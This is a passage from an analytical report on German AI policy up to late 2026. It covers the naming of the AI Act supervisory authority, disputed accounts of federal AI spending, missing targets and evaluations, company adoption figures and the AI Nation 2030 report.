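Member states had until August 2025 to name their supervisory authorities, and Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. The Bundestag debated the necessary law on 11 June 2026, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported that it passed. The law took effect on 29 July and covers responsibilities, support for innovation and fines, according to Techkoll's *Tysk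 lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026).

On the same day, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal agency that also regulates energy and telecommunications networks, announced that it was taking on the central role immediately. This may give Germany something like the national centre of competence for algorithmic systems that the Data Ethics Commission recommended in 2019 to help specialised regulators. In 2021 vzbv found no sign that the government was setting up such a centre, and hoped that the future AI authority would be well enough equipped to do that work.

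Whether it is remains open. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement by the association of testing companies, welcomed the central authority but called for building up capable supervision quickly. The association's members stand to gain from demand for testing. The consultancy blog Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that data protection authorities usually matter more to companies that use AI. That is plausible, because data protection law applies whenever a system processes personal data, even if the AI Act hardly restricts that system.

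### Does trustworthy AI sell?

Consumer advocates and the government agreed on more of the commercial argument than their disputes suggest. Responding to the industry's fear that caution would slow AI down, vzbv also expected stricter rules to increase the use of AI, because much of the public's distrust comes from being unable to see whether a system obeys the law. Both sides were predicting how people would behave, and the evidence for that prediction is indirect.

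Companies' use of AI does not show whether trust has to come before adoption. By the government's figures, the share of German companies using AI more than doubled between 2019 and 2023, but a company may hold back for lack of staff or data as well as lack of trust. ChatGPT gained its first users very quickly without a European quality mark. This is some evidence against the idea that trust has to come first, though people trying a free chatbot risk much less than a hospital or a bank buying a system.

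Stronger evidence comes from Europe's own developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which reportedly pressed for weaker rules. If buyers would pay extra for trustworthy AI, both companies should have had something to gain from strict rules that their American competitors also had to meet. They may have believed in the quality mark and still feared the cost of compliance, which is a heavier burden for a small company. Even so, they did not act as if the rules would bring them customers soon.

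Under the AI Act, every supplier in the EU market must now meet the same legal minimum, so a quality mark that shows only compliance cannot set a German product apart. A German company would have to exceed the minimum in a way that buyers can recognise, or benefit from knowing the rules earlier and better than its rivals. The 2018 strategy includes a version of the second idea in its chapter on standards: "Those who set the standards determine the market." vzbv likewise hoped that European rules would become an international model, as the EU's data protection law had.

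The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, supported European leadership in its *Response to the 2020 European Commission’s White Paper on AI* (2020). But it argued that Europe still had to earn its "voice" in the world, and that this would require a strong position in the technology itself as well as rules.

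## Spending, targets and coordination

The German government first pledged €3 billion for AI and later raised this to €5 billion. The 2019 federal budget provided the first €500 million, for that year and the years after. The additional €2 billion came from the pandemic stimulus package of June 2020. It is harder to establish how much of the total was new money and how much the ministries have paid out, partly because the government has counted its AI spending in at least three ways.

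### Five billion or three and a half

In a November 2023 reply to the CDU/CSU, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government gave a smaller sum. It said it had budgeted €3.5 billion of additional funds for 2018 to 2025, meaning money on top of the ministries' ordinary programmes. This sum includes the stimulus package. If the package's full €2 billion was additional, only €1.5 billion of the original €3 billion was too, and the other €1.5 billion had to come out of ordinary budgets. This split is an inference, since the government did not state it, but it fits the research ministry's statement that it also pays for AI projects from outside the additional funds.

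By October 2023 the ministries had spent €1.57 billion of the additional funds and committed another €1.25 billion to specific projects. The result looks quite different depending on the total one divides by:

| October 2023 | Amount | Share of €3.5 billion | Share of €5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | €1.57 billion | 45% | 31% |
| Spent or committed | €2.82 billion | 81% | 56% |

Five years into the roughly seven-year programme, a minister could therefore say that four-fifths of the money was in use, while a critic could say that less than a third had reached recipients. The critic's figure is less fair because it leaves out part of the spending: the €1.57 billion covers only additional funds, while the €5 billion apparently also includes money from ordinary budgets.

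Some delay is also normal, because ministries pay research grants in instalments over several years. By November 2020, the federal government was supporting 20 large projects, each worth more than €10 million, through the economics ministry's AI innovation competition, but had paid out €16.5 million in total.

The latest tally comes from the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), an independent body that advises the federal government. According to *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), a chapter of EFI's annual report, about €5 billion was available and the government had used only €2.8 billion of it for specific projects by the end of 2024. That is almost exactly the total that had been spent or committed by October 2023. Either the ministries committed almost no new money in the next fourteen months, or EFI used the older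 count. In both cases, some of the €2.8 billion may not yet have been paid out. The government does not appear to have published a final figure for 2025, although the funding period ended almost a year ago.

In February 2024 the federal government told the AfD that it had invested €1.54 billion in AI across all ministries in 2022 and 2023. This was nearly as much as it had reported three months earlier for the whole period since 2018. The two figures almost certainly cover different spending, since the research ministry alone spent about €268 million between 2018 and 2021. The February figure probably includes AI projects funded from ordinary budgets.

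The February reply is still the best source on how the money was spent. Research funding received €730 million, start-ups and smaller companies €209 million, infrastructure €182 million and professorships €28 million. The government could not clearly assign the remaining roughly €390 million to any of these categories. For 2024 it had committed €836 million, about 0.18 per cent of the federal budget.

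Some of the researchers Germany had recruited with its Humboldt professorships thought the government was spending far too little on AI. They called for more investment at a meeting in Aachen in September 2023, and one later said that funding would have to increase tenfold. The government replied that their declaration overlapped heavily with measures it had already started.

### How the research ministry reached €1.6 billion

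The research ministry's AI spending rose every year, from €17.4 million in 2017 to €41.9 million in 2019 and €120.2 million in 2021. These figures cover only the AI centres of excellence, the AI service centres, cooperation with other countries, and programmes the ministry had expanded with additional funds. Spending averaged €67 million a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with the €27 million a year that Harhoff and colleagues had given as planned federal spending for that period. The AI Strategy therefore seems to have raised research spending considerably, although the two counts differ somewhat.

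Against this background the €1.6 billion that the ministry announced with the AI Action Plan in 2023 looks like another great leap. Spread over a four-year legislative term, it comes to €400 million a year, more than three times the 2021 figure. The CDU/CSU noticed that the measures in the ministry's own summary added up to only about €1.2 billion and asked how the larger sum had come about. The ministry had added together

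- money it had already paid out since the start of the term,
- money it had committed to current AI projects, and
- spending and commitment authorisations that it had provisionally entered in the draft budget for 2024.

A commitment authorisation allows a ministry to sign contracts that later budgets will have to pay for. Part of the €1.6 billion was therefore permission to spend, subject to parliament's approval, and some payments could fall after the end of the term. Some of the money also predated the plan, since the ministry's 2024 budget included €232.8 million from the stimulus package that the previous government had agreed in 2020.

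The ministry had also changed how it counted AI spending. Up to 2022 it reported only its share of the additional funds. For the AI Action Plan it added projects clearly connected to AI that it financed in other ways. It conceded that the figures before and after the change are "only partly comparable". The rise from €120 million to €400 million a year therefore reflects both real growth and a wider definition, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

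### The missing indicators

The government declined to set national targets in 2018 and was soon criticised for it. EFI called for measurable indicators in its 2019 report. The same year, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the think tank behind the 2018 outline, worked with appliedAI to design such indicators. The appliedAI paper *Mit Indikatoren zum Erfolg!* (2019) argued that competing narratives dominated the debate about Germany's position in AI and that politicians needed empirical evidence to react faster. Bitkom complained in 2020 that the AI Strategy lacked priorities and measurable targets.

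In the autumn of 2020, members of the liberal FDP asked the government why it had decided against performance indicators. The government replied that it was compiling indicators to follow trends in AI and would keep developing them, but it named none. It said that each ministry supervised its own measures under the normal budget rules. It could not yet say whether there would be benchmarks for the extra €2 billion, because it had not decided how to spend the money.

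Budget supervision checks whether a recipient used a grant for the agreed purpose. Finding out whether the grant made a difference requires comparing the companies or institutes that received support with similar ones that did not, and this is much easier to plan before the money goes out. In February 2021 three AfD members, Cotar, Espendiller and Schulz, asked in *Fortschreibung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* whether the government had commissioned an outside evaluation. Five years later EFI found that there were still no robust evaluations that allowed causal conclusions about the funding.

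The shortage of measurable targets is partly understandable, because AI is a method used in fields such as robotics, medicine and materials research, and there is no agreed definition of an AI patent, start-up or even researcher. But the government could still set targets for individual programmes. In 2020 it planned to fill 30 Humboldt professorships for AI by the end of October 2024. Universities had filled 20 by the end of that year, so the programme clearly missed its target. Few other measures had both a numerical target and a deadline.

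The later coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and FDP promised to strengthen investment in AI "measurably". When the AfD asked what this meant, the federal government answered that spending more and turning spending into measurable results more effectively could both help, but it did not specify an amount or a result.

Poor coordination was the other recurrent complaint. Three ministries had written the AI Strategy together and then ran their own programmes. Cotar and colleagues asked about friction and duplicated work between them. *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021), a motion by the FDP's parliamentary group, credited the strategy with laying some foundations but described its projects as still uncoordinated. The FDP was in opposition at the time and joined the government eight months later. EFI's more neutral account from 2026 also describes the programmes run by the EU,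 the federal government and the Länder as fragmented.

### What outside reviewers found

The closest thing to an outside review is by the OECD (2024), which used its own data and interviews from 2023 to compare Germany's AI sector with those of other countries and examine how far the government had carried out the AI Strategy. The review drew partly on a research programme that the German government finances, though this did not necessarily soften its findings. The OECD did not test whether particular grants had worked.

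According to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), the OECD confirmed that Germany was strong in basic research but found considerable deficits in financial support for companies, computing infrastructure, skilled workers and data. Bitkom blamed these weaknesses for the slow spread of AI in companies and public offices. The association had an interest in the finding about company support because its members would benefit from more of it. In *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025), Bitkom asked the incoming government to update the AI Strategy, fund it better and add a separate strategy for applications.

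EFI reached a similar conclusion with more recent data. It rated Germany and the EU as capable in research, middling in patented inventions and comparatively poor at developing innovative products:

- Germany produced 14,415 AI publications in 2024, the fifth-highest national total. It was still behind Britain, which the research ministry wanted to overtake.
- In international patent applications for 2020 to 2022 it led the EU but was well behind Japan and South Korea. These figures are too old to test the AI Action Plan.
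- Nine notable AI models came from Germany between 2023 and 2025, against eleven from France. Most of the German ones originated in research institutions, often with American partners.
- Large German data centres had a publicly documented capacity equal to about 26,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's standard processor for AI. The data cover only a fraction of the world's large centres, but the American capacity was greater by orders of magnitude.

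Most of Germany's AI computing capacity is publicly owned, so the EU's state aid rules limit how companies can use it. In its February 2024 reply, the government acknowledged that companies, especially the Mittelstand and start-ups, had too little capacity for large models. It also rejected the AI industry's proposal for a large public computing centre as unsuitable and added that it had no money for one.

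### AI in companies

Judged by the figures, the aim of bringing AI into companies has had the most visible success. The study behind the 2020 Update found that about six per cent of companies used AI. A survey by the consultancy PwC, which the FDP quoted in its question that autumn, had found four per cent using it and two per cent introducing it. EFI reports that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the share at 11.6 per cent in 2023 and 26.0 per cent in 2025. Eurostat's figures cover companies with at least ten employees. In 2025 the share was 57 per cent among companies with 250 or more employees and 23.1 per cent among those with 10 to 49, compared with an EU average of 17.0 per cent for the smaller group.

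Several facts weigh against crediting the AI Strategy with this rise. The early studies and the Eurostat surveys covered different companies and used different questions, so the step from six to 26 per cent is only a rough comparison. The fastest growth came after 2023, when generative AI had become cheap and easy to use everywhere. Germany ranked eighth in the EU in 2025, behind countries including Denmark (42.0 per cent) and Finland (37.8 per cent), and would probably have stood out more if a national programme had been the main cause.

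Eurostat's question covers both a company where a clerk drafts letters with a chatbot and a factory where AI agents run part of the logistics. EFI therefore takes the figures only as a sign of the general trend and draws no conclusion from them about how well companies use AI.

By November 2020, more than 50 AI trainers had made over 3,400 direct contacts with companies, well above the pledged 1,000 a year. More than half of the smaller companies that the support centres helped later digitised something in their own business. But the government could not separate the trainers' effect from that of the centres' other services, and companies that ask for advice on digital technology may well have invested anyway.

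Federal money was also a small part of total AI spending in Germany. EFI cites an estimate that the country spent around €20 billion on AI in 2023, counting research, data and equipment from public and private sources. Federal ministries together invested an average of €770 million a year in 2022 and 2023, equal to about four per cent of that total. The share is approximate because the two figures define AI spending differently. Well-placed grants can prompt private spending, but nobody has collected the strong evidence needed to show that federal money drove the rest.

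### The AI Nation 2030 report

The government that took office in 2025 began to set numerical targets. Its Hightech Agenda, a programme for key technologies, provides roughly €1.5 billion for AI. BMFTR's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a May leaflet from the reorganised research ministry, sets the aim of generating ten per cent of Germany's economic output with AI by 2030. The accompanying plan, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*, assigns milestones to particular ministries and aims for four times as many AI start-ups in 2030 as in 2025. At least one milestone is less definite, calling only for a "substantially" higher number of German AI products. The ten per cent target will also be difficult to check unless the ministry defines which output counts as AI-based.

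According to *Deutschland als KI-Nation* (2026), a news report from early July, the coalition wanted to coordinate AI policy better within the government. A task force of the ministries started work on 2 July under Markus Richter, a state secretary in the digital ministry. It first recorded what the ministries were already doing and then looked for gaps. The government needed this inventory almost eight years after adopting the AI Strategy, which lends some support to the FDP's old complaint.

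Digital minister Karsten Wildberger presented the result at the Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 and 3 November. He wants both speed and trust, according to Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026). Hesse's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026) counts 18 key measures with measurable goals. They are meant to spread AI in companies and public offices, build up independent computing infrastructure, secure access to the most advanced models, attract skilled workers and make the use of AI safe. The ministries regard the next 12 to 18 months as especially important. The task force is now to meet at least quarterly at state secretary level, and monitoring is to show where the plan needs changing, arrangements that critics had been asking for since 2019.

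The most detailed criticism so far is *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, which campaigns for digital rights. The organisation objects that only ministries sat on the task force and that they relabelled much of what they were planning anyway, including data spaces, easier immigration for skilled workers and the German AI safety institute. It found that the new items still lacked money or regulatory substance, and that the EU's AI Act and other digital laws hardly appeared.

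It did find one new element, an explicit policy on the most capable models. Germany wants secure access to the leading foreign systems, European models as a fallback, specialised models for industry, and research into alternative designs for AI and chips. The critics fear that secure access to foreign systems will in practice mean continued dependence on American suppliers, and that the European projects will serve to disguise it.

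A list of existing plans can be useful if it makes somebody responsible for them, so the complaint about relabelling is less serious than the one about money. The funding problem is clear in computing, where the report includes the "AI gigafactories", EU-backed data centres with a capacity of about 100,000 H100 chips each. EFI puts the investment at €3 billion to €5 billion per plant. The EU will pay up to 17 per cent, and the participating member states must contribute at least as much. For a single plant in Germany with the full EU share, the national contribution would be at least €510 million to €850 million. The upper figure is more than the government had committed to all AI projects for 2024. EFI also warns of high running costs, since German electricity is expensive and the chips last only three to five years.

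The AI Nation 2030 report does not seem to formally replace the AI Strategy. Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, calls it the task force's first joint roadmap, and neither Hesse nor the digital rights campaigners mention a decision to withdraw the older document. The AI Strategy never had legal force and its funding period ran only until the end of 2025, so there was little to repeal. The new target year falls one year after the current legislative term ends, so a different government may have to account for the result.
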